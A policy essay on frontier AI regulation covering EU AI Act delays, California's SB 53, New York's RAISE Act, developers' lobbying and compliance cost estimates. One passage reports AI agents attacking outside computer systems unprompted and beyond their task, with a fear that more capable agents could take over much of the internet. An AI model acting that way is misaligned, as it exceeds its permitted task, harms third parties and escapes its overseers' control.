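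It is hard to know whether a duty lowers the chance of a disaster at all. Even if a disaster were quite likely, a duty to publish a document might do nothing to prevent it. Some sceptics reject the risk itself, including President Trump, who has called AI's existential risks a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Chamber of Progress made a more moderate objection to the RAISE Act, telling Governor Hochul that nobody had shown an urgent need to act on that scale.

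If the imagined harm is large enough, the same arithmetic can justify almost any rule. WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) calls for a temporary pause on developing dangerous AI systems until their makers prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. A pause would also deprive people of the benefits of using those systems, a loss that compliance budgets don't include. The argument is therefore most convincing for cheap duties such as incident reports, while expensive ones require an estimate of how much danger they would remove.

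### One delay after another

A civil society letter published by epicenter.works, a digital rights group, describes a "vicious cycle of delays" in putting the AI Act into effect. Such a cycle could start when a government puts off setting up its regulator because it expects a deadline to move. As the deadline approaches, the missing regulator can then become a reason to move it.

Events in 2025 fit the pattern. In July the Commission rejected the chief executives' request for a pause, but only "at this stage", as Agence Europe put it. Four months later it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Campaigners had expected this, and EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) is dated six days after the executives' request. Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act* later said that earlier fears of lower protection "have now materialised".

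The argument holds only if expecting a delay causes some of the unreadiness. That is plausible for governments but less so for the technical standards, which were already late when small technology firms asked for more time in European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*. If there is a cycle, calls for delay should also continue, and Meta did keep asking for a pause after the Omnibus passed. But the frontier developers' duties stayed on schedule, probably because the Code was finished and there was a single enforcer.

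### The weakest law as a template

New York rewrote its stricter RAISE Act to match the milder SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the result as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws. Critics worry about what the next state will do, because if companies complain about every difference between laws, legislators will find it easiest to copy a law that companies already accept.

Copying can also help supporters of regulation. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Bores and his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, said it showed that safeguards were "both necessary and possible" (New York State Senate, *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, 2025). New York also kept some stricter terms, which the bill's sponsors present as protections beyond California's (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*).

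Even if legislators copy weaker laws, a developer that sells everywhere may find it simpler to run one safety process that satisfies the strictest law, as METR's sample framework suggests. The weakest law would then matter most if amendments removed the stricter ones or a federal law overrode them.

### Taking the developer's word

The second request in the November letter is based on the point that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A developer that understates its training compute might escape those duties altogether. One that reports a weak test as a strong one, even by honest mistake, might keep a dangerous model on sale.

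Self-declaration has some value because, under SB 53's whistleblower rules, staff could expose a company that lies about risk. But those rules do little when everyone inside the company has missed the same problem, which is a good reason to bring in outside testers.

Industry has responded by trying to organise the checking itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, though he thinks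 it leaves questions open.

Critics doubt that companies will keep voluntary promises when they become expensive. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the president's AI accord lets companies define their own oversight. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, CeSIA said the pledge lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes the middle position that self-regulation can work if it is backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

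### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety research to prevent binding rules. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between two ways to reduce the burden of a law. A company can avoid the law, or it can get the law changed, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge add that technology can help companies change laws as well as avoid them.

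Civil society critics' main example is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add safeguards if a model has certain capabilities, but they also describe the science as too young to write into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of California's SB 1047 in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet in its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic says its evaluations provide "strong evidence" of what a model can do. Companies also help pay for the research needed to improve the science, and that research then makes the voluntary system look more credible.

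Yew and Judge find similar uses for open-source releases and for alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act. The final law exempts some of it, but open-source models with systemic risk must still meet the safety duties for such models. Automated alignment, in which AI systems supervise other AI systems, can make it harder to tell which person or company is responsible for a failure.

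They also complicate the demand for outside verification. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies an incentive to rate them highly. An evaluator that depends on developers for its income could have the same problem. Government testing isn't a complete solution either, since Britain's AI Security Institute often doesn't publish its results or report whether a company acted on them. The November letter's signatories would need to make sure that the EU's own checks were independent and that someone could see the results.

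Yew and Judge's evidence is mostly incentives and public statements, which show how safety language could hold off a law but not that it did. They don't claim that the safety techniques fail, or that companies adopt them in bad faith. The two Anthropic statements are also a year apart, and the science may have improved in between. A test could also be good enough to catch some dangers and, at the same time, too immature to write into a statute. Article 55 avoids this problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluation without naming particular tests. A company that says it is too early for a law could at least say what would have to change before one is appropriate.

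### Whether the existing laws were worth defending

Critics disagree about how much safety there was to lose. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes even SB 1047 as a narrow measure, with basic documentation and review requirements for a small class of models. At least one close observer of the companies' lobbying thought both SB 53 and the RAISE Act were too weak to make a real difference, though he acknowledged that experts he trusted were more hopeful. If he was right, the original RAISE Act would not have provided much safety, so later cuts to it removed little.

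Bores thinks a modest law is still worth having. He would prefer a federal one, but told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". The November signatories want existing law enforced. WeMove Europe wants companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before they build or release them, which goes well beyond anything in the AI Act or the laws of California and New York.

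Campaigners also disagree about which harms matter. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people shouldn't trust AI executives but should believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous. She wants strict rules that deal with both harm already done and future harm. Much European campaigning is about harm already done. EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), for example, defends the public register of high-risk systems, not a duty on frontier developers.

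The argument over weak laws is about what happens after they pass. A weak law could be a first step, because it sets up an office and incident reporting, and legislators can strengthen it later. It could also take the place of a stronger law by letting legislators say they have dealt with the problem. New York will be an early test after 1 January 2027, when its regulator can start writing further rules.

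## Regulators and developers who want simple rules with full protection

The officials who rewrote these laws mostly deny that they traded safety for simplicity. They say companies get fewer procedures and more consistent laws while the public keeps the same protection. Some of the largest frontier developers now also ask governments for binding rules that are easy to follow. Critics suspect the developers want rules that their rivals can't afford to comply with.

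### What governments say they kept

The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Parliament said in its announcement that the changes would help companies comply "while maintaining the law's main provisions and risk-based approach". More than a quarter of the members taking part abstained, though the count doesn't show whether they thought the changes went too far or not far enough.

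The announcement highlights a postponement, a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, and an end to overlapping rules on machinery. The postponement temporarily removes a duty, while the ban adds one. The machinery change keeps the protection only if the remaining rules cover the same dangers. The phrase "main provisions" is too vague to distinguish these cases or to show whether a cut is procedural or substantive.

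Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reported to governments and the Parliament on the same programme. According to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, published in November 2026, she wants to continue with a "regulatory deep cleaning" of Europe's digital laws. The announcement pairs simplification with enforcement but offers no test either. Its examples of enforcement concern online platforms and national governments, not AI developers. Her report stops at 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's power to enforce the frontier duties began, so this gap is unsurprising and next year's report will be more informative.

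When Newsom signed SB 53, he said California had shown that it could protect communities while its AI industry kept growing. Hochul presented the RAISE Act as building on California's framework, so that two leading technology states would share one benchmark. A shared benchmark saves companies work, but two states can match their laws by strengthening the weaker one or by weakening the stricter one, and neither governor explained how to tell which had happened.

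The equivalence condition that both states attach to federal incident reporting comes close to a check on whether simpler rules keep full protection. Legislators could ask of any amendment whether it removes a test the developer has to run, lets the developer release a model it would otherwise have to hold back, or keeps people outside the company from learning something they would have learned before. Moving the transparency report into the model card passes this check, while dropping an outside audit or postponing a duty fails. Determining whether the final texts pass requires a clause-by-clause comparison, which none of these official statements includes.

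### Six developers from 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute recorded most of the companies' positions up to late 2025. The table adds their later statements and the EU Code of Practice, which all six had to accept or refuse in 2025.

| Developer | 2024: California's SB 1047 | 2025: state laws, preemption, EU Code | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Supported SB 53; opposed a ban on state AI laws; signed the Code | Asked for compulsory outside testing and government power to block a release |
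| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to align with federal and global rules; supported preemption; signed the Code | Asked Congress for compulsory rules; backed four California bills |
| Google | Opposed | Its trade groups opposed SB 53 and the RAISE Act; wanted federal leadership; signed the Code | Head of Google DeepMind backed the direction of Anthropic's plan |
| Microsoft | No clear position of its own | A trade group representing it opposed the RAISE Act; signed the Code | Chief executive backed independent evaluators, with reservations about who controls AI |
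| Meta | Opposed | Its trade groups opposed the RAISE Act; supported preemption; refused the Code | Asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act |
| xAI | Founder Elon Musk supported it | Silent on SB 53, the RAISE Act and preemption; signed only the Code's safety chapter | Musk backed Anthropic's plan |

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In 2024 it argued that SB 1047's requirements, including third-party evaluations and incident reporting, would hinder innovation. By September 2026 it was asking Congress to require both.

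A company's silence on a bill is hard to interpret, because its trade association may be opposing the bill, as happened with Google and Meta on the RAISE Act. Companies' positions on SB 53 are also disputed. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI and Meta as having no public stance on the bill. But OpenAI wrote to Newsom urging California not to add requirements of its own, which others reasonably counted as opposition, and Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it.

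Anthropic's record is more consistent, though not entirely so. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says the company helped to pass the RAISE Act, but its policy chief, Jack Clark, had criticised the bill in 2025. Anthropic also shifted on who should regulate. It had defended the states' right to set safety standards, but then said while endorsing SB 53 that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level".

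### The turn in June 2026

The fullest proposal from a developer for simple but strong rules is Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026. He explains that Anthropic had asked only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law could have required a lot of useless work. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. A legislature would take longer to correct such a list than a company would take to rewrite its own policy.

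Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for stricter rules. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier AI poses a serious threat to computer security. He compares AI regulation to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Under his plan:

- Models above a computing threshold would need outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three.
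- The government could block or reverse a release if a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism.
- The testers would be either a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

The plan is simple because it covers only four dangers. It is also much stronger than the laws of California and New York, neither of which lets a regulator stop a release because of a bad test result. Amodei adds that compatible rules across countries would be more effective and less burdensome. The governors make the same argument for alignment on a smaller scale. He explicitly supports lighter regulation in other areas, such as drug approval, where he worries that regulators will be too slow to approve medicines that AI helps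 to discover.

Other executives wanted a formal framework that month because of the Trump administration's improvised decisions. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that the industry had donated heavily to Trump's campaign in the hope that he would leave AI alone. His administration instead imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. Executives at frontier companies told Politico that these decisions did more damage than anything President Biden had proposed.

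A company can plan around a published rule more easily than around decisions that officials make one model at a time. This is a believable motive for wanting published rules, and it requires neither concern for safety nor hostility to rivals. But a predictable rule can be lenient, so an executive who would prefer almost any written law to the events of June may still oppose outside testing.

### The September 2026 calls for regulation

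On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, and mandatory pre-deployment evaluations. The requirements would depend on what a model can do. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the company would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted, and that it endorsed four California bills on subjects including independent safety assessments. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reports that the company also backed the FRONTIER Act, a federal measure that would require third-party reviews.

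Three days later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, including the AI company Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to and the attacks had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet.

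He proposes three steps, none of which is a halt to training. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, access like that of employees, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other developers. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

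The response was unusually warm for an industry of competitors. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed another look. Altman promised to bring in embedded evaluators too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators but said AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". White does not name Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the supporters.

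OpenAI followed on 21 September by calling for the United States to lead an international effort on technical standards for frontier AI, including recursive self-improvement. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the company asks for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, and a way for national and international standards to complement each other. If regulators everywhere accepted the same measurements, a developer could test a model once and use the results in every country.

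The EU has required incident reporting since 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks Washington to lead a global AI standards push*). OpenAI had already signed the Code that sets the reporting deadlines when it called for American leadership. Its call could therefore extend an existing duty to countries that lack one, or start a new negotiation that ends with weaker terms. The word "complementary" favours the first reading, but a commitment to treat the EU's requirements as a minimum would be better evidence.

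### The charge that rules would block rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture means shaping a rule or regulator to serve the industry, in this case by using the rule against smaller competitors.

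Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a more detailed version of the charge the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he says AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them, setting the pace for everyone and asking for exemptions from competition law. He calls this "a cartel by any other name". His main precedent is American credit rating. In 1975, he writes, the securities regulator recognised three rating firms and never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cites European carmakers, who won an exemption from competition rules in 1985 by arguing that safety required them to control who sold and serviced their cars.

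Gomez has a commercial interest too. Cohere presents itself as an alternative to American suppliers, and it benefited when the US government restricted a competitor, as Riehl (2026) describes in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. But the mechanisms Gomez fears are plausible whoever describes them, and Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also used the phrase "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026).

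The developers' first reply is that the rules mainly apply to large companies. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so Anthropic was asking for duties on itself and its largest competitors. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the hurdles for small companies that aren't at the frontier. The revenue threshold largely answers Sacks's complaint about start-ups, at least for these two laws.

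A revenue threshold protects a start-up only until it becomes successful enough to threaten the leaders. A medium-sized challenger just above the threshold would pay the same fixed costs as the leaders out of much smaller revenue.

Another problem is that a shared limit on the pace of AI development could preserve developers' current ranking. If every developer slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead and sells the best product for longer. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such an agreement would remove the competitive penalty for being careful, but a company trying to protect its lead would also want it.

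Open-weight models are another point of suspicion. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that most of the biggest AI companies, but not Anthropic, signed a July 2026 letter from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, supporting such models. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps secret, so strict rules on open release would hurt its cheaper competitors. It could equally have stayed out for safety reasons.

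Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, worries that the industry's rules would be too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails because a bank listens to its supervisors only because the government can punish it. This is a good objection to voluntary evaluators, but it applies less to Amodei's June plan, which would let the government block a release. Karpf and Gomez could both be right if the leading developers wrote rules that were easy for themselves and expensive for everyone else.

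### Telling a sincere request from a self-serving one

A developer's motives are probably mixed, and public statements are easy to make. The burdens a company accepts before its rivals have to are better evidence. Anthropic did commit to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, says they have started work. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does this, but not always. White reports that shortly before the September essay, Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. It may have had good reasons, but outside testing was the main thing it was asking governments to require.

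How a company treats bills that might actually pass also helps show whether its support for regulation is sincere. A company can easily praise a future federal law while opposing every state bill, and OpenAI came close to doing so in 2025. In 2023, it lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, the same year Altman told the US Senate he favoured licensing powerful models. OpenAI's support for four specific California bills in 2026 is therefore more persuasive than its call for global standards. It would be more persuasive still if its lobbyists asked for the same things in private, but outsiders can check that only where lobbying papers are public, as they are in Germany.

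Gomez's credit-rating example is a reason to look at who may do the testing. If any qualified evaluator could apply under published criteria, a small, closed group of testers would be less likely. Amodei's June plan partly does this, because the government would authorise private testers according to set standards. The essay doesn't settle who would pay them, so the conflict of interest that Yew and Judge describe could remain.

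An established company gains most from a federal law that caps what states can demand and shields it from lawsuits. In the November essay, Amodei says a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Those terms would leave Anthropic exposed to stricter state laws and to lawsuits. They are also hard to reconcile with the draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress by October, which would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then promised to reword the bill.

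## What compliance costs a frontier developer

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the Code of Practice or SB 53, as they now stand, costs a frontier developer. Most of the figures quoted in this debate are for older drafts, other kinds of AI system or the whole European economy. The two most detailed estimates for frontier developers come from a group that wanted stricter rules and a critic of the RAISE Act. Both are tiny compared with what these companies spend and earn, but neither includes the cost of a late release, which could easily be larger than everything they do include.

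### The Future Society's sum for the AI Act

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the fullest estimate of compliance costs for the EU. The Future Society, one of the groups behind the November 2026 letter on enforcement, published it while negotiators were finishing the AI Act. The paper estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a set of duties on general-purpose models that the European Parliament proposed in June 2023 and the EU never enacted. The Future Society chose this draft because it was the strictest under discussion, so the result should have been an upper bound. The group then used the result to argue for tougher rules than the negotiators were considering.

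The sum covers the extra work for one model, such as one trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold the EU later adopted for systemic risk.

The developer first has to evaluate the model itself. The Future Society assumed this would take five full-time staff three months, on top of the testers these companies already employed. Three are operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year. The other two are researchers on €424,906 a year, the highest salary the group could find for such work, which it took from an Anthropic job advertisement. Three months' pay for all five comes to about €362,500.

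An outside evaluation then costs the developer about €92,000. This covers an expert for ten days at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in other evaluator fees, and the equivalent of one and a half of the developer's employees helping for a month. The Future Society expected one such model in ten to fail and need a second evaluation, so it multiplied the cost by 1.1 and got €101,162.

Documentation adds €360,000, mostly for a quality management system, which is the set of written procedures a company uses to make sure it complies. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that such a system would cost roughly €330,000 and technical documentation €20,000 to €30,000.

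The three items add up to €823,662. The Future Society put the total investment in the model at €60.7 million, including hardware, electricity and a year of salaries. The compliance cost is 1.36% of that investment, or 1.34%, the published figure, if the total also includes the compliance cost.

A model trained with 10^26 operations costs more to check than one trained with 10^24, but not a hundred times more. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation of the larger model would take a little over five months, that outside evaluation would take three months, and that nine models in ten would fail the first time. The paperwork would cost the same for both models. The table shows these two models and one at the AI Act's eventual threshold, which falls between them.

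| | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | about €483,000 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | about €981,000 | about €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
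| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

Some of these assumptions understate the cost of compliance relative to investment. The Future Society charged the full price of the chips to a single model, although a company can use the same chips to train several. If the developer of the largest model spread its hardware over four models, the share would rise from 0.07% to about 0.26%. Thirty days of outside expert time also seems too little for a frontier model. If ten experts worked full time for three months, the total would be about €4.4 million, or 0.2% of the investment.

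The larger problem is that The Future Society's estimate omits cybersecurity, which Article 28b required and Article 55 now does. Keeping a well-equipped intruder away from the model weights could cost more than all the evaluations together. The group would answer that it counted only costs that the law adds, and that a company with a billion-euro model has its own reasons to guard it. That's fair, but the estimate then depends on knowing what developers would have done anyway. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares existing industry practices with a late draft of the Code, but doesn't estimate costs.

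Still, only very large errors would matter for frontier developers. If compliance for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP cost ten times what The Future Society calculated, it would be about 0.7% of the investment.

### Rinehart's hours for the RAISE Act

Rinehart started from the opposite view, that supporters of AI safety bills understate the bills' costs. For his June 2025 estimate of about one extra employee, he asked several leading language models to read the RAISE Act and work out how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

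He didn't convert these hours into dollars, but an earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), used a rate of $148 an hour for a cybersecurity consultant. At that rate, the first year would cost between $158,000 and $416,000, and each later year between $41,000 and $237,000. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, so the company takes in $416,000 in a little over three minutes. A frontier developer's lawyers probably charge far more than $148 an hour. At $1,000 an hour, the highest first-year estimate would be $2.8 million, or about 22 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

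Rinehart estimated the cost of complying with the committee version of the bill, which included regular third-party audits and fines of 5% to 15% of a model's computing cost. The final version dropped the audits, so compliance should cost less. However, an estimate based on staff hours would leave out the developers' share of the regulator's running costs, and for the committee version it would presumably have left out the auditors' fees too.

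A language model has no records of what companies spend on compliance, so it is hard to know how accurate its estimates are. In his March article, Rinehart had tried to check the method by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok about rules that already had official estimates. One was a US Commerce Department proposal, made under President Biden, to require quarterly reports from frontier developers. The department expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to apply to at most 15 companies, which is about 333 hours each if all 15 reported. ChatGPT's estimate for the first year was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140.

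Rinehart concluded that officials tend to underestimate such costs. He may be right, but this comparison doesn't show it. One of the three answers was below the official figure and another was only slightly above it. The official figure also depends on the assumed number of companies, and with five instead of 15 it would be 1,000 hours each. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and cites a government review that found official counts of paperwork hours wrong by huge amounts in both directions. If the official numbers are that unreliable, we can't use them to judge whether the language models did well.

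Industry groups, including TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce, told the Commerce Department that its estimate of 5,000 hours was much too low. Rinehart found only one critic of the estimate who gave a dollar figure. The head of a cryptocurrency payments business put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At $148 an hour, the department's 333 hours would cost about $49,000, but even $815,500 is a small amount for a frontier developer.

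Frontier developers could resolve much of the uncertainty about compliance costs themselves. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so each developer now has nearly a year of records on how many people worked on compliance and for how long. A company that thinks outsiders underestimate the burden could publish those figures.

### Where the 17% and the €400,000 come from

Some people cite much larger figures, saying that the AI Act could add 17% to the cost of developing AI or that compliance could cost €400,000. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies both figures to "AI systems and models" and argues that costs this high tempt companies to get around the law.

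Neither number is about frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) attributes the 17% to a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues. The AI Act was then still a Commission draft with no special duties on general-purpose models. The costly duties in that draft applied to high-risk systems, so a 2021 estimate must be about those.

The €400,000 figure is harder to trace. Marino and Lane cite a 2024 article by Koh and colleagues for it, and they apply it only to "some types of AI systems". It probably also goes back to 2021. The Commission's €330,000 for a quality management system, plus the cost of documentation, comes to about €360,000, and that assessment was also about high-risk systems.

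A company that already has such procedures would pay much less. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the omnibus proposal, cites the 2021 assessment's maximum of around €10,000 for companies that follow standard business procedures. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500 for some high-risk systems. So €10,000 and €400,000 can both be reasonable figures for a high-risk system, depending on what the company already had in place.

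*Red Teaming AI Policy* treats the 17% as equivalent to the €400,000. The two match only if the system costs about €2.4 million to develop, a believable budget for a hiring tool. The Future Society put the investment in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at €457 million. Seventeen percent of that would be €78 million, about 75 times the cost of complying with Article 28b under the group's own method. A frontier developer therefore doesn't face a 17% surcharge, though it may have other reasons to look for ways around the AI Act.

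### What the omnibus was supposed to save

The European Commission estimated in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that its changes to simplify the AI Act could save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The working document shows how officials calculated these figures.

| Proposed change | Yearly saving | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, not companies, become responsible for promoting AI literacy among staff | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies at €1,000 each |
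| High-risk duties wait until standards are ready | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million in compliance and verification costs |
| The AI Office takes over some supervision from national authorities | €3.7 million | 62 fewer officials |
| More medium-sized companies may use simplified documentation | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies at €2,000 each |
| Providers no longer register systems exempted from the high-risk category | €148,500 | 1,485 companies at €100 each |

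None of these lines concerns the duties on general-purpose models, so the estimated saving on a frontier developer's safety obligations is zero. Like any other company, it would save a little on AI literacy, €1,000 if it were average. It might also find it easier to deal with one regulator for products built on its own models, though the Commission counted that saving only for public authorities.

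The literacy line makes up half of the high estimate and three quarters of the low one, and it is based on a guess. The Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the AI Act early and got 44 responses. About a third put their extra yearly cost at up to €10,000, and others put it higher. Officials reasoned that large companies were overrepresented and that firms would train staff anyway, so they settled on "up to" €1,000.

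Legislators then kept part of the duty. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that companies still have to support AI literacy, under softer wording, and register exempted systems in a simplified way. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the literacy duty was revised but remains in force. The actual saving must be smaller than the Commission's figure, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what the softer duty costs.

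The estimated saving from the delay has a different weakness. The same survey asked companies how much more they would pay to comply without standards. A fifth said at least 80% more, about an eighth said 50% to 80%, and about a quarter said 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission's average of 34% can be reproduced only by counting those companies as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57%, so the Commission may have underestimated how much late standards would cost. The Commission also listed the saving as annual, but a delay saves this money only until the duties begin. If the standards are ready by then, the extra cost would have disappeared without any further change in the law.

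Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, puts the total saving at up to €429.5 million, which is the Commission's higher figure without the saving for public authorities. She notes that the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical. A larger figure sometimes cited, savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, comes from the European Commission's *Digital Package*. It also covers changes to data and cybersecurity law, and cookie banners alone account for more than €800 million a year.

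According to the working document, there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" under the existing rules because most of the AI Act did not yet apply.

### Late releases

A late release could cost a frontier developer more than all the staff time in these estimates. The Future Society included the cost of a second outside evaluation when a model fails its first, but not the sales lost during the three-month delay. If a new model would raise a company's $2 billion annual revenue by 5%, each month of delay would cost about $8 million in sales, several times The Future Society's total for the largest model.

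None of the laws makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model. Staff can write the documents that California and New York require while others test the model. The Code of Practice is more likely to delay a release, because its tests have fixed thresholds.

If those tests find something dangerous and the developer doesn't release the model, it would be odd to count the lost sales as a burden of regulation. The concern is a delay to a model that turns out to be safe. A developer can shorten that delay by testing during training, but an outside evaluator may not be available when needed. Nobody has estimated how often this happens.

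### Uncertainty, secrets and repeated work

Unclear rules cost a company money even if it never breaks them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as one violation. Suppose a company promises to repeat a test every month and forgets for a year. A court could count this as one violation or as twelve, or perhaps as 60 if the lapse affected five models, so the maximum fine could range from $1 million to $60 million.

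The largest developers can afford these sums, but their lawyers will want to avoid them. The cheapest way to do that is to promise less, because a framework that commits the company to test "regularly" is much harder to violate than one that specifies a month. Some of the harm from legal uncertainty may therefore fall on the public, who get a vaguer document, and that harm would never appear in a company's compliance budget.

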